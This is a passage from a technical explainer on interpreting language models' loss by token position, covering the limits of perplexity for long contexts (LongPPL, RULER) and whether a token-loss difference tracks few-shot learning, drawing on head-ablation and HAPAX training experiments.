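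These comparisons use one training run per design. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that runs differing only in their random seed vary by about 0.02 nats in average loss. A second run could therefore move the point where the loss curves cross, though the broad pattern would probably stay the same. If the curves meet at a shallow angle, a small shift in one of them would move that point by hundreds of tokens.

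#### Copied heads and unfamiliar languages

The grown model may perform better partly because growing it copies induction heads. Kapl and colleagues took the twelve heads, out of 576, that scored highest for induction behaviour in the finished model and traced each back through the duplications. All twelve came from four heads in the original four-layer model. Ten of them came from just two heads, both of which already showed strong induction behaviour before the model first grew.

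Copying explains the looped model's gains less well. Its strongest induction heads had an average score close to the ordinary model's, but its loss fell more with context.

On the unfamiliar artificial languages, the grown and looped models' advantage appeared after about 15 symbols of the first string in a new language and peaked around the fourth string. The advantage didn't keep growing within each string after the first. The looped model's result is harder to attribute to looping because that model was twice as wide as the other two. The researchers picked each design's best settings instead of matching widths.

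#### Learning from context or from memory

To see when models acquire in-context learning and whether they keep it, Kapl and colleagues reused Singh and colleagues' task of labeling handwritten characters. One test used ten characters not seen in training, with new labels in each sequence, so the model could learn the labels only from the context. The other used familiar characters that were missing from the context, so the model had to recall their labels from training.

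They compared four small models:

- an ordinary transformer with 12 layers
- an ordinary transformer with four layers
- a looped model that runs four layers three times
- a grown model that starts as the four-layer one, reaches eight layers at step 50,000 and 12 at step 100,000

In the first experiment, labels stayed fixed throughout training, so models could also succeed by memorizing them. Over 40 million steps, accuracy on the context test again rose early and then declined, while accuracy on the memory test improved. The grown and looped models kept more of their ability to learn from context than the 12-layer model did, but they scored lower on the memory test, with the looped model scoring lowest.

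This could be a small-scale version of what happens on text. A model that stores less knowledge predicts early tokens worse and relies more on the preceding context. The looped model fits that description well because it has fewer parameters in which to store knowledge.

In the second experiment, the researchers reassigned the labels in every sequence, which made memorizing useless. All four models came close to 100% on the context test within a million steps. The looped, grown and four-layer models did so sooner than the 12-layer one.

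The four-layer model makes these results hard to interpret. Like the looped and grown models, it learned from context earlier than the 12-layer model, and in the first experiment its final accuracy on both tests was about the same as the grown model's. All three of these quicker models began with only four distinct layers to train, so shallowness could explain much of the apparent effect of reusing layers. Even that explanation is uncertain, because Singh and colleagues had found no consistent effect of depth on how long in-context learning lasts. The experiments do support the idea that a deep model can inherit a shallow model's tendency to use the context. They used four training runs per model in the first experiment and eight in the second, so in that respect they are more reliable than the comparison on text.

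### A lead that comes mostly from early tokens

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that starts ahead and loses ground, unlike the alternative designs discussed so far, which start behind and improve their relative position.

An ordinary transformer with full attention attends to every earlier token, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. The researchers' model attends only to about the last 8,000 tokens. To retain information from older tokens, it keeps training as it processes the text. After each batch of about 1,000 tokens, it takes a step of gradient descent on its own prediction errors and updates weights in the last quarter of its layers, whereas in-context learning usually leaves the weights unchanged. During the original training, the researchers optimized the model's loss after such updates, so that it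 would start from weights that adapt well.

One paper compares 3-billion-parameter models of several designs, with a separate copy of each adapted to every context length tested, up to 128,000 tokens. Its main graph plots average loss against context length. At 128,000 tokens, the paper's new model has a lower average loss than the full-attention model, by about the same margin as in shorter contexts. A reader could easily conclude that the new model makes better use of distant text.

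The new model has lower loss than full attention at every position, but the difference is small near the end of the context. Most of the average advantage comes from earlier tokens. The advantage is already present in the first 1,000 tokens, before the new model has made any update. At that stage the two models do the same computation and differ only in their weights, so learning during reading can't be the direct cause of this early advantage.

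Tandon and colleagues think a full-attention model's weights have to be good for every position in the context, while their own model's weights have to be good only for the next batch, because they are then updated. Kaplan and colleagues gave much the same explanation for their models with an eight-token context. The explanation fits the curves, but the researchers offer it as an intuition and didn't test it separately.

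The updates still appear to help, since a similar model with the 8,000-token window and no updates had the worst average loss of all the designs at 128,000 tokens. They appear to let the model match full attention's loss late in the text, while its different starting weights give it a lower loss early on.

The token-loss difference, G, would be misleading here in the opposite direction from the looped model's case. If one model's loss is 0.10 nats lower than another's at the early position and 0.01 nats lower at the late position, its G is 0.09 nats lower, even though it predicts better at both positions.

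These graphs have a logarithmic horizontal axis, so on a plot from token 1 to token 128,000, the first 1,000 tokens take up more than half the width but make up less than 1% of the tokens in the average. A lead of 0.5 nats confined to those tokens would lower the average loss by only about 0.004 nats. The early advantage must therefore extend well beyond them to account for most of the total advantage.

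A loss curve for one training context is a poor guide to what a model trained on longer sequences would do. The two models' curves don't cross in the 128,000-token plot, even though they nearly meet at 32,000 tokens in the shorter one. The 128,000-token curves look like the shorter ones stretched out, because they come from models adapted to the longer context.

### Where recurrent models stop improving

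Some differences between architectures appear only thousands of tokens into the text. Lin and colleagues designed the Forgetting Transformer, which can reduce attention to older tokens by an amount that depends on the text. They compared it with an ordinary transformer and three recurrent models, whose memory has a fixed size. All five models had about 760 million parameters and trained on roughly 48 billion tokens in sequences of 16,384.

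Both transformers' losses kept falling throughout that training context, and the Forgetting Transformer's was lower. The recurrent models' curves began to flatten around position 5,000 and were level after 10,000. The test text was rolled, so harder late passages can't explain the flattening, and the transformers kept improving on the same text, so the more distant tokens did contain useful information. The flattening is a much clearer sign of a limit on context use than any difference in G between positions 50 and 500, because those positions come long before the curves flatten. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found a similar divergence with LSTMs, an older recurrent design, which matched transformers on tokens early in the context but fell behind on later ones.

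The Forgetting Transformer's lead over the ordinary transformer grew when the researchers trained on longer contexts and shrank when they trained larger models on more text. Tandon and colleagues likewise found that their model's lead over full attention shrank as they increased model size and training data, then roughly levelled off from about 760 million parameters or 48 billion training tokens. A result from a single small size may well overstate a new design's advantage at larger sizes.

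Other changes to the architecture also affect the comparison. Lin and colleagues tested the forget gate both in a standard transformer and in an improved one with several other changes to each layer. For the smaller models, with 360 million parameters, these were the average losses over the training context, converted from perplexity.

| | Without forget gate | With forget gate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard layers | 2.01 | 1.98 |
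| Improved layers | 1.92 | 1.89 |

The forget gate lowers the loss by about 0.03 nats with or without the other improvements, which lower it by about 0.09 nats. The best model's loss is therefore about 0.12 nats lower than the standard transformer's, but the forget gate accounts for only about a quarter of that difference.

The curves are less reliable beyond position 16,384. The Forgetting Transformer's loss kept falling there at some learning rates and training durations but not others, and longer training often made the loss there worse. Lin and colleagues suggest that models may gradually overfit to the context length they are trained on.

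### Checklist for a fair comparison

- Run both models on the same documents, and roll the text or check that late tokens aren't easier.
- Use models with the same tokenizer. Converting loss to bytes makes different tokenizers comparable, but it doesn't remove every effect. When Tandon and colleagues moved to a newer tokenizer, their 3-billion-parameter model's lead over full attention grew by about 0.01 nats.
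- Match the training context, and compare the curves only within it.
- Match the training text and the number of training tokens. State whether the models also match in parameters, training computation and computation per prediction, since they can rarely match in all three.
- Tune the learning rate separately for each design. Lin and colleagues found that the best rate for the Forgetting Transformer was often higher than for the ordinary one.
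- Avoid checkpoints taken just after a change to the model. Immediately after one of Kapl and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models had some of its layers duplicated, its token-loss difference was about −0.72 nats.
- Plot both models' absolute losses from the first token to the last. A second plot of one minus the other makes small gaps and crossings easier to see.
- Report several pairs of positions, such as 1 and 10, 50 and 500, and 500 and 5,000, with the loss at both ends of each pair.
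- Train each design more than once if possible. With only one run each, treat a gap in average loss of 0.02 nats as undecided.

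## Whether falling loss over long contexts means the context is used

A language model's loss can keep falling over a long document while the model gets steadily worse at finding facts in the text. Loss that is still falling at position 100,000 therefore doesn't show that the model can answer questions about a document of that length, such as a 250-page contract. AgentWiki's *Meta Llama 4 Scout* nevertheless cites low loss over 10 million tokens of code as a demonstration of "robust long-context comprehension" in a model that Meta trained on sequences of 256,000 tokens.

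### How an average hides the important tokens

Studies of long contexts usually report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. An average loss of 2 nats gives a perplexity of 7.4, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing evenly among seven tokens. The average weights every token equally, but most tokens can be predicted from nearby text alone.

In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem using LongEval, a test that gives a model a long list of labeled numbers and asks for one of them. The standard answer repeats the wording of the question before giving the number, so only the number itself depends on the list. When they lengthened the list from 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, the accuracy of one model, CLEX-7B, fell from 82% to 24%. Its loss on the number rose from 0.27 to 0.95 nats, but its loss on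 the rest of the answer rose only from 0.80 to 0.81.

Ordinary documents are similar. In long government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens became more than 2 nats easier to predict when the model could see distant text. Suppose 2% of a document's tokens need distant text, and a fault in the model raises the loss on them from 1 nat to 3. The model has lost much of its ability to use distant text, but its average loss rises by only 0.04 nats. A model with this fault but slightly better general knowledge of English would have the same average loss as one without the fault.

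### Evidence against perplexity

Models with lower perplexity consistently do better at tasks on short texts, but the correlation is much weaker on long texts, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025). Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the correlation on long texts in *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?*, using three models with context windows of more than 100,000 tokens. They measured average loss on 50 books, in chunks of 76,000 tokens. They also gave each model a list of 3,200 people and their cats' names, about as long as one chunk, and asked for the name of one person's cat.

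| Model | Average loss on books | Cats named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| YaRN | 1.88 | 6.5% |
| LLaMA 2, limited to 4,000 tokens | 1.94 | – |
| LongLoRA | 2.00 | 48.5% |
| Yi | 2.07 | 38% |

YaRN had the lowest loss but could hardly ever name the cat. LongLoRA did best at this and at every question-answering and summarization test. LLaMA 2 could use only the 4,000 tokens before each one it predicted, yet it had a lower loss than two of the long-context models.

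The comparison slightly favours LLaMA 2, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. The other models started each chunk with no context, while LLaMA 2 had 4,000 tokens of context at almost every position. But this difference affects only the first 4,000 tokens of each chunk, about 5% of the text. To explain the whole gap between LLaMA 2 and LongLoRA, the missing context would have to raise LongLoRA's loss on those tokens by about 1.3 nats on average, which is implausible.

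A more serious weakness is that the models differ in much more than how they use distant text. Yi, for example, has its own base model and tokenizer, so its loss per token isn't strictly comparable with the others'. In a second paper, *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the same three models on six books and found that increasing the context from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens lowered each model's average loss by only 0.06 to 0.08 nats. The gap between YaRN and Yi was about 0.16 nats at both lengths, and the three models ranked in the same order at every length from 2,000 tokens up. Ranking them by average loss therefore mostly compares how well they predict from nearby text.

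Ranking the models by how much their loss fell gives a different order. Between 4,000 and 64,000 tokens, the average loss fell by 0.075 nats for LongLoRA, 0.063 for Yi and 0.059 for YaRN, which is the same order as their scores on the cat test. This is only weak evidence that the fall in loss reflects retrieval better than the level of the loss does, because the differences are tiny and two rankings of three models match by chance one time in six.

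*Giraffe* (2023) measures perplexity on only the last 256 tokens of each document and varies how much text comes before them, so tokens with little context can't dilute the result. Perplexity rose sharply when the context was too long for a model to handle. Within the range a model could handle, perplexity was less sensitive than a line-retrieval task to a decline in context use, and the two measures ranked the models differently.

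### Extending one model in several ways

In *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024) removed most of the differences between models. They used ten methods to extend the 4,000-token context window of a single model, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, mostly to 32,000 tokens. For the methods that required further training, they used the same collection of long texts.

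Some of the methods keep exact attention, in which each token can attend to every earlier one, and change only how the model encodes position. Others approximate attention to save computation, usually by skipping part of the text. The table gives results for seven of the ten methods at 32,000 tokens. RULER is a set of 13 artificial tasks, such as finding several hidden items or following a chain of references.

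| Method | Attention | Perplexity on books | RULER score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTK-32K | Exact | 5.79 | 59 |
| PI | Exact | 5.85 | 58 |
| YaRN | Exact | 5.85 | 37 |
| NTK-Frozen (no further training) | Exact | 14.52 | 1 |
| LM-Infinite | Approximate | 6.71 | 12 |
| Landmark | Approximate | 8.13 | 14 |
| LongLoRA | Approximate | 9.89 | 4 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that perplexity and task scores agree well for exact attention, and they suspect that earlier studies found otherwise because of noisy data and poorly controlled comparisons. They say LongLoRA and Landmark deviate slightly from this trend. The clearest exception is LM-Infinite, which attends only to a few tokens at the start of the text and a local window of about 4,000 tokens. Its perplexity is respectable, but it can't retrieve much from outside that window. Hu and colleagues found much the same when they limited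 LLaMA 2 to 4,000 tokens, so the two sides of the dispute agree on this case.

The agreement for exact attention also depends almost entirely on one method. Perplexity and RULER score have a correlation of −0.93 across the six exact methods, but without NTK-Frozen, which did badly on both, the correlation is between −0.2 and 0.1, depending on which of the paper's two slightly different sets of perplexity figures one uses. PI and YaRN have nearly the same perplexity but differ by 21 points on RULER. Five models are too few to show that there is no relationship, but this study doesn't show that perplexity can rank models that all work reasonably well.

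The difference between the two designs explains most of the apparent disagreement. When every model starts from the same base, a large difference in perplexity probably comes from how well the extension worked, so outright failures are easy to see. Models built on different bases also differ in their general skill at predicting text, which can easily outweigh any difference in how they use distant tokens.

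Loss by position can reveal differences that are lost in the average. Lu and colleagues plotted it for the original LLaMA 2 and two long-context extensions of it, YaRN and NTK-32K. LLaMA 2, which read the text in separate 4,000-token chunks, had the lowest loss over the first 4,000 tokens, so both extensions had made short-range predictions worse. After that, both extended models had lower loss than LLaMA 2. But at very distant positions, YaRN's loss returned to about LLaMA 2's level while NTK-32K's stayed lower. At those positions YaRN was getting little or no net benefit from its extra context, which fits its much lower RULER score. The average perplexities of YaRN and NTK-32K differ by only about 1–2%.

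### Averaging over the tokens that gain

Fang and colleagues propose to keep perplexity but calculate it only on tokens that depend on distant text. Their measure, LongPPL, works as follows.

1. Choose a strong long-context model as the evaluator. It selects the tokens and can be different from the model under test.
2. Have the evaluator predict each token twice, once from all the preceding text and once from only about the last 4,096 tokens.
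3. Subtract the second log probability from the first to get the token's gain from distant text.
4. Keep the token if its gain is more than 2 nats and its log probability with full context is above −2. In other words, distant text must make the token at least 7.4 times as likely, and the evaluator must then give it a probability of at least 13.5%.
5. Run the model under test with full context, average its loss over the tokens kept, and take the exponential.

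In their example, a story introduces a dog called Buddy and mentions the name again much later. At the later mention, the evaluator gives "Buddy" a probability of 0.8 with the whole story but 0.1 with only the recent text. The gain in log probability is ln(0.8/0.1), or 2.08 nats, so the token is kept. A token whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2 gains only 0.69 nats and is excluded.

The second condition in step 4 removes tokens that remain hard to predict even with the distant text. Without it, LongPPL's correlation with task scores almost disappeared. The two conditions together separated the number from the rest of the answer on LongEval with 98% accuracy, compared with 86% for the gain alone.

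Fang and colleagues calculated LongPPL for nine models on 50 government reports of up to 32,000 tokens, and compared it with the models' scores on three sets of long-context tasks. A good measure should have a correlation close to −1 with those scores, because models with lower perplexity should score higher.

| | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
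| Perplexity on repeated phrases only | −0.41 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

The middle row shows that LongPPL does more than pick out repeated phrases. The result also holds with other evaluators, including the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which gave correlations of −0.96, −0.89 and −0.90. But LongPPL doesn't work when each model selects its own tokens. Seven of the nine models then scored between 1.64 and 1.68, presumably because each selected tokens that it already predicted well.

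Nine models is still a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.84 is wide, from about −0.40 to −0.97. LongPPL is very probably informative, but it's uncertain how informative. The reports were also no longer than 32,000 tokens, so a good score on them wouldn't answer the developer's question about 100,000 tokens.

A training experiment also gives evidence that these tokens matter. Fang and colleagues trained LLaMA 2 on long books and gave up to five times the usual weight to tokens that distant text made easier to predict. After 100 steps, the model scored 46% on LongEval, compared with 24% after ordinary training. In some other set-ups, the improvement was small or absent. *Beyond Length* compares long and short context in the same way to choose whole training documents, and reports substantial gains on long-context benchmarks after extending a model from 8,000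 to 64,000 tokens.

#### A test on short texts

LongPPL predicted accuracy less well than plain perplexity in a test on mathematical reasoning. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school-level maths problems with solutions written in 14 styles. To predict which style would lead to the highest accuracy, they measured how well the model predicted each kind of solution before training. Plain perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82 with later accuracy (higher is better), while two versions of LongPPL had 0.60 and 0.62.

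Prasad and colleagues suggest that the solutions were too short for a long-context correction to help, since they fit within the short contexts of 64 and 256 tokens that the two versions used. Their figures don't fully support this, because in eight of the 14 styles the average solution was longer than 256 tokens. Another possible reason is that few tokens in a short solution gain 2 nats from earlier text, which would leave LongPPL very few tokens to average. The test also compared different texts using one model, whereas LongPPL is meant to compare different models on the same text. The result is a good reason not to use LongPPL as a general replacement for perplexity, but it is little evidence against using LongPPL on long documents.

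### Which tokens gain from distant text

In the second paper by Hu and colleagues, doubling the context from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens lowered the loss on 40–45% of tokens and raised it on 35–42%. The average fell by less than 0.01 nats. A slight downward slope late in the curve can therefore be the net result of many small improvements and nearly as many small increases in loss. This is compatible with the finding that few tokens improve by more than 2 nats, because most of these changes must be far smaller.

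Nouns and adjectives gained most from the longer context, while function words such as prepositions and pronouns gained little. The first token of a word usually gained more than the rest. For example, if the tokenizer splits a surname into three parts, the model may need a mention from 40,000 tokens earlier to predict the first part, but it can largely predict the other two from the first.

The more often a five-token phrase appeared in the newly added text, relative to the text already in context, the more the loss on its last token fell (rank correlation between 0.31 and 0.53). Rare tokens were more sensitive to context than common ones, but only when the added text left the phrase's relative frequency unchanged.

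Much of the gain therefore seems to come from recalling names and phrases. This recall does use distant text, and it would help the model answer a question about who signed a contract. It is much weaker evidence that the model could notice that a clause on page 12 contradicts one on page 200.

Hu and colleagues also found that models become more confident as the context grows, including when their top guess is wrong. They suggest this may explain part of the fall in loss. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens and is right 80% of the time, but gives its choice a probability of only 0.6. Its average loss is 0.59 nats. If a longer context raises that probability to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.50, even though the model makes the same choices.

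### When perplexity prefers the less accurate model

Too much confidence has the opposite effect. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), all at Google DeepMind, analyse a model that chooses between two answers with the same confidence every time. If it is right a fraction *a* of the time and gives its choice a probability of *c*, then

average loss = −a × ln(c) − (1 − a) × ln(1 − c)

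A model that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.50 nats. One that is right 85% of the time with a confidence of 0.99 has an average loss of 0.70, because each wrong answer has a loss of 4.6 nats. A developer choosing by perplexity would pick the first model. The second is better if only the answers matter, but the first may well be more useful if someone uses the model's confidence to decide which answers to check.

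The researchers looked for this effect by training a small transformer to tell whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of ones. On new strings of similar length, checkpoints with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate, and the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.94. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, and the most accurate checkpoint had some of the worst perplexity. The task is artificial, and transformers are known to perform poorly on it when inputs are longer, but a developer who tests a model beyond its training length is in a similar position.

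Their other argument is that averaging can hide a model's errors when it copies a string of bits. They prove that if a transformer with a common type of position encoding can confidently copy an endless string to any length, then for every sufficiently long piece of it there is another string that the model copies wrongly with almost the same perplexity. The second string can differ in a single bit. In a long string, changing one bit affects the model's predictions so little that the model still outputs the original string. If the model gives the changed bit a probability of 0.001, the loss on that bit is 6.9 nats, which adds 0.07 nats to the average over 100 bits but only 0.0007 over 10,000. Experiments with Gemma 3 4B, a public language model, showed the same trend, though the results were very noisy.

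Veličković and colleagues point out that LongPPL largely avoids this second problem because it averages over far fewer tokens. But it uses log probabilities, so it can still rank a less accurate model higher if that model's confidence is better calibrated.

### What the end of the curve can show

A steep rise in loss usually means the context is too long for the model. In the controlled study, YaRN's perplexity on mathematical text was 2.6 at its training length of 32,000 tokens and 106 at 64,000, where its RULER score was zero. A gentle rise is harder to interpret, because the late passages may be harder to predict. The developer can check by having the model predict the same tokens from only the 4,000 before them. If the loss is then lower, the more distant text is making predictions worse and would be better left out for this kind of text.

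A flat tail means that extra text doesn't improve the average prediction on these documents. As on shorter texts, the curve doesn't show whether the model is unable to use the distant text or the text holds little that helps. Worse predictions on some tokens may also cancel out better predictions on others. Landmark's perplexity on books stayed between 8.11 and 8.15 at every length from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens. Landmark still scored 51 out of 100 at finding a single sentence hidden in a long text, although Lu and colleagues say it struggled to retrieve text from outside its local window.

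A falling tail is evidence that the model gets some net benefit from distant text, provided that the late tokens aren't easier for some other reason. Part of the slope may also come from the falling entropy of the text itself, which *L²M* (2025) gives as the likely cause of the decline in loss across positions in books. A falling tail also doesn't mean that the model can reliably find a particular fact. These are the results for NTK-32K, the best of the extended models by perplexity:

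| Length in tokens | Perplexity on books | RULER score |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 6.32 | 87 |
| 8,000 | 6.09 | 78 |
| 16,000 | 5.92 | 70 |
| 32,000 | 5.79 | 59 |
| 64,000 | 5.76 | 46 |

Each time the context length doubled, the model predicted books slightly better but did worse on the tasks. These results are compatible because a longer book gives more clues about names and style, while a longer retrieval test adds more wrong items to choose from.

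The developer should therefore first check that the fall at 100,000 tokens is real. Doubling the context to 64,000 tokens lowered the loss of Hu and colleagues' models by less than 0.01 nats, which is too little to detect by comparing different passages. It is safer to keep the passage fixed and vary the text before it. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) does this for the last 256 tokens of code repositories begun in 2025, and also includes an ordinary plot of loss by position. Even if the loss on the fixed passage falls, the developer still has to test whether the model can use the contract, by asking it questions about full-length contracts. The answers should be at different depths, and some should require combining clauses that are far apart.

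## Whether the score tracks few-shot learning

A language model can get better at doing tasks from examples while its token-loss difference, G, falls. In all three of the 3-billion-parameter models that Kapl and colleagues trained, G fell during training while the average score on 19 tasks, with ten worked examples each, rose. G also barely changes with model size, whereas few-shot accuracy generally rises with size, as the 2020 paper on GPT-3 showed.

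Neither comparison is conclusive, because few-shot accuracy also depends on general knowledge. A model that has learned more capital cities will do better on a country-to-capital task even if it is no better at working out the task from the examples. Experiments that disable parts of a model or change its training provide stronger evidence.

### Function-vector heads

A function-vector head is an attention head that passes on a representation of the task the examples demonstrate, something like "give the capital of this country", rather than copying an earlier token as an induction head does. The rest of the model can then apply that task to a country that isn't among the examples.

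Yin and Steinhardt find these heads by testing whether each head's output from intact prompts helps the model answer prompts whose examples have been shuffled. The intact prompts might list ten countries with their capitals and then name an eleventh country. They record each head's average output over many such prompts. They then shuffle the capitals, so that France goes with Cairo and Egypt with Lima, and run the shuffled prompt with and without replacing one head's output with its recorded average. If the replacement raises the probability of the correct capital from, say, 0.05 to 0.12, that head scores 0.07 on the prompt.

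They averaged these scores over many tasks and called the top 2% of heads in each model its function-vector heads. To check that these heads encode the task, they added up the heads' average outputs and inserted the sum into runs on shuffled examples. This restored most of the lost accuracy in most models.

Few attention heads are among both the strongest function-vector heads and the strongest induction heads. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by each score did not overlap, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores are related. A typical function-vector head has a higher induction score than 90–95% of the heads in its model, and the reverse is also true. It is therefore easy to attribute the effects of one kind of head to the other.

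### Removing one kind of head at a time

The 12 models came from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families and had 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Yin and Steinhardt disabled 1% to 20% of the attention heads in each model by replacing their outputs with averages. They then measured accuracy on 19 tasks not used to find the heads, with ten examples in each prompt and 100 prompts per task.

They first removed the heads with the highest scores. Removing function-vector heads hurt accuracy most, but removing induction heads still hurt it more than removing random heads did. Earlier studies had found the same for induction heads, including *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022), which examined a 66-billion-parameter model.

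Removing the top 10% of heads by induction score also removes many strong function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment with what they call exclusion. When removing either type of head, they left the top 2% of the other type in place.

With exclusion, removing induction heads from models with more than 1 billion parameters lowered few-shot accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered it severely, and the difference between the effects of removing induction heads and function-vector heads grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

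The results for G showed the opposite pattern, but less clearly. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected G more than removing function-vector heads did, but this gap shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind didn't affect G much more than removing random heads did. The evidence that the two measures depend on different heads is therefore strongest for mid-sized models.

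Kapl and colleagues repeated the test on their ordinary, grown and looped models, using tasks such as translating words into German and picking the first of five items. They scored answers by how many words matched the correct answer. In all three 3-billion-parameter models, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads hurt G more. The grown and looped models relied more on induction heads for both than the ordinary model did, so the importance of a kind of head depends partly on the architecture.

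The sizes of the two effects aren't directly comparable. In the few-shot test, Kapl and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs only at the end of the prompt and while the model wrote its answer. In the test on ordinary text, they replaced them at every position.

#### Why the subtraction hides function-vector heads

G misses most of the contribution of function-vector heads because removing them raises the loss by a similar amount at positions 50 and 500, whereas removing induction heads raises it more at later positions.

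In the grown and looped models that Kapl and colleagues tested, induction heads eventually became more important than function-vector heads for late tokens, but not in the ordinary transformer. Much of the effect of function-vector heads may occur within the first 50 tokens, where G can't measure it.

### Training a model without a reward for copying

Disabling heads in a finished model doesn't show whether they mattered earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads, and they never saw the reverse. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that learning to copy helps a model develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. If so, a jump in G might at least be an early sign of few-shot learning.

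Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training two 1-billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one without the reward for copying. They called the second model HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

HAPAX's training loss left out every token that completed a repeated pair. Once "Mrs Dursley" has appeared in a passage, when "Dursley" follows a later "Mrs", it doesn't count toward the loss, although the model still reads it. The later "Mrs" usually does count, because an induction head can't predict the start of a repeated phrase. The rule removed 31.7% of tokens from the loss.

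To check that this suppressed copying, the researchers gave the models 25 random tokens, repeated the first 24, and asked for the 25th. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model was right 93.7% of the time and HAPAX 13.3%. A third model, trained with the same share of tokens left out at random, scored 93.5%, so HAPAX's low score came from which tokens were left out, not how many. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads became strong at finding the token to copy. Only one did in HAPAX, and it developed gradually.

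#### What happened to G

The phase change disappeared in HAPAX. In two extra pairs of runs with different random seeds, the ordinary models' G peaked at 0.45 nats by step 1,600 (about 3.4 billion tokens) and then settled at 0.42. HAPAX's G stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative, meaning its predictions were worse at token 500 than at token 50.

The design partly explains this fall. Repeated pairs are more common late in a document, so more of the late tokens are ones HAPAX was never trained to predict. For every token that counted towards the training loss, copying an earlier continuation would have been wrong, so training rewarded HAPAX for avoiding repetition. Of the ten HAPAX heads that attended most strongly to earlier matches, six lowered the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two in the ordinary model.

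#### What happened to few-shot learning

If G measured few-shot ability, HAPAX's score would mean that it had failed to learn from context. Şahin and colleagues tested HAPAX's few-shot learning on 34 tasks that require producing an answer rather than picking it out of the input, such as forming a past tense or translating a word. Each prompt had five examples.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary | HAPAX |
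|---|---|---|
| All 34 tasks | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| All 34 tasks, correct answer kept out of the examples | 15.1 | 22.1 |
| Word forms and meanings (4 tasks) | 30.3 | 39.8 |
| Translation into English (8 tasks) | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Tasks on whole sentences or passages (3 tasks) | 39.2 | 9.4 |

The second row is there because some tasks have very few possible answers. Naming a musician's instrument, for example, has only four, so the correct one often appears among the examples by chance. The ordinary model scored 23.9% on this task but 0% when the researchers kept the correct answer out of the examples, so it had apparently been repeating answers from them.

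But HAPAX's lead in the second row probably exaggerates its ability. If the task is to label a sentence positive or negative and the correct answer is "positive", keeping that answer out of the examples means all five must be negative. A model that learns from them then has some reason to answer "negative", while a model that avoids repetition is more likely to be right by accident. HAPAX scored 17.4% on this task under normal conditions and 36.8% with the correct answer kept out. A larger HAPAX model, with 2.8 billion parameters, went from 28.8% to 86.7%.

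Tasks with many possible answers are a fairer test because keeping the correct one out changes little. On these tasks, HAPAX beat the ordinary model at past tenses (78% to 55%) and capital cities (42% to 30%), but both models were poor at translation. All the models did better on most tasks with five examples than with one, so the examples helped.

The timing is even stronger evidence against G as an early sign. In the extra runs, with correct answers kept out of the examples, the ordinary and HAPAX models both scored below 3% until step 3,000 and then improved together. By then the ordinary models' G had been high, near its final value, for 1,400 steps. The HAPAX models learned the tasks without ever reaching a high G.

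#### What the experiment leaves open

HAPAX usually did much worse than the ordinary model on few-shot tasks where the answer was in the input. For example, it picked the first of three items correctly 19% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary model. G may well be informative about tasks like that.

HAPAX could also still copy some of the time. At the end of training, its accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66% below the ordinary model's. This weak, slowly learned copying might be enough to help few-shot learning develop. The experiment is good evidence that few-shot learning doesn't need the sudden jump in G, but it doesn't rule out a role for copying.

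The main comparison used one run per model. Results from the extra runs were consistent with it, although those runs used different hardware and number formats. The results for the 2.8-billion-parameter pair were also consistent with it, with HAPAX averaging 25.2% on the 34 tasks and the ordinary model 23.0%.

### A stricter rule and weaker results

HAPAX's rule removes only exact patterns, so the model could still benefit from learning approximate copying. For example, "National" with a space before it is a different token from "National" without one, but treating them as the same could improve predictions. Olsson and colleagues had suggested that induction heads in large models complete approximate patterns as well as exact ones.

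Şahin and colleagues therefore trained a stricter variant, Thresholded-HAPAX. Its training loss also left out a token if that token and the one before it both resembled the tokens of an earlier pair. They judged resemblance by comparing the ordinary model's vectors for the tokens, and set the threshold so that each token matched about four others on average. The rule removed 52.5% of tokens from the loss.

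The variant copied even less, with accuracy on repeated random tokens 89% below the ordinary model's. But its average on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9%, about half the ordinary model's 20.6%. With correct answers kept out of the examples, it scored 12.8% and the ordinary model scored 15.1%. It did nearly as well as the ordinary model on capital cities (29.1% against 29.6%) and better on translation (7.9% against 4.3%).

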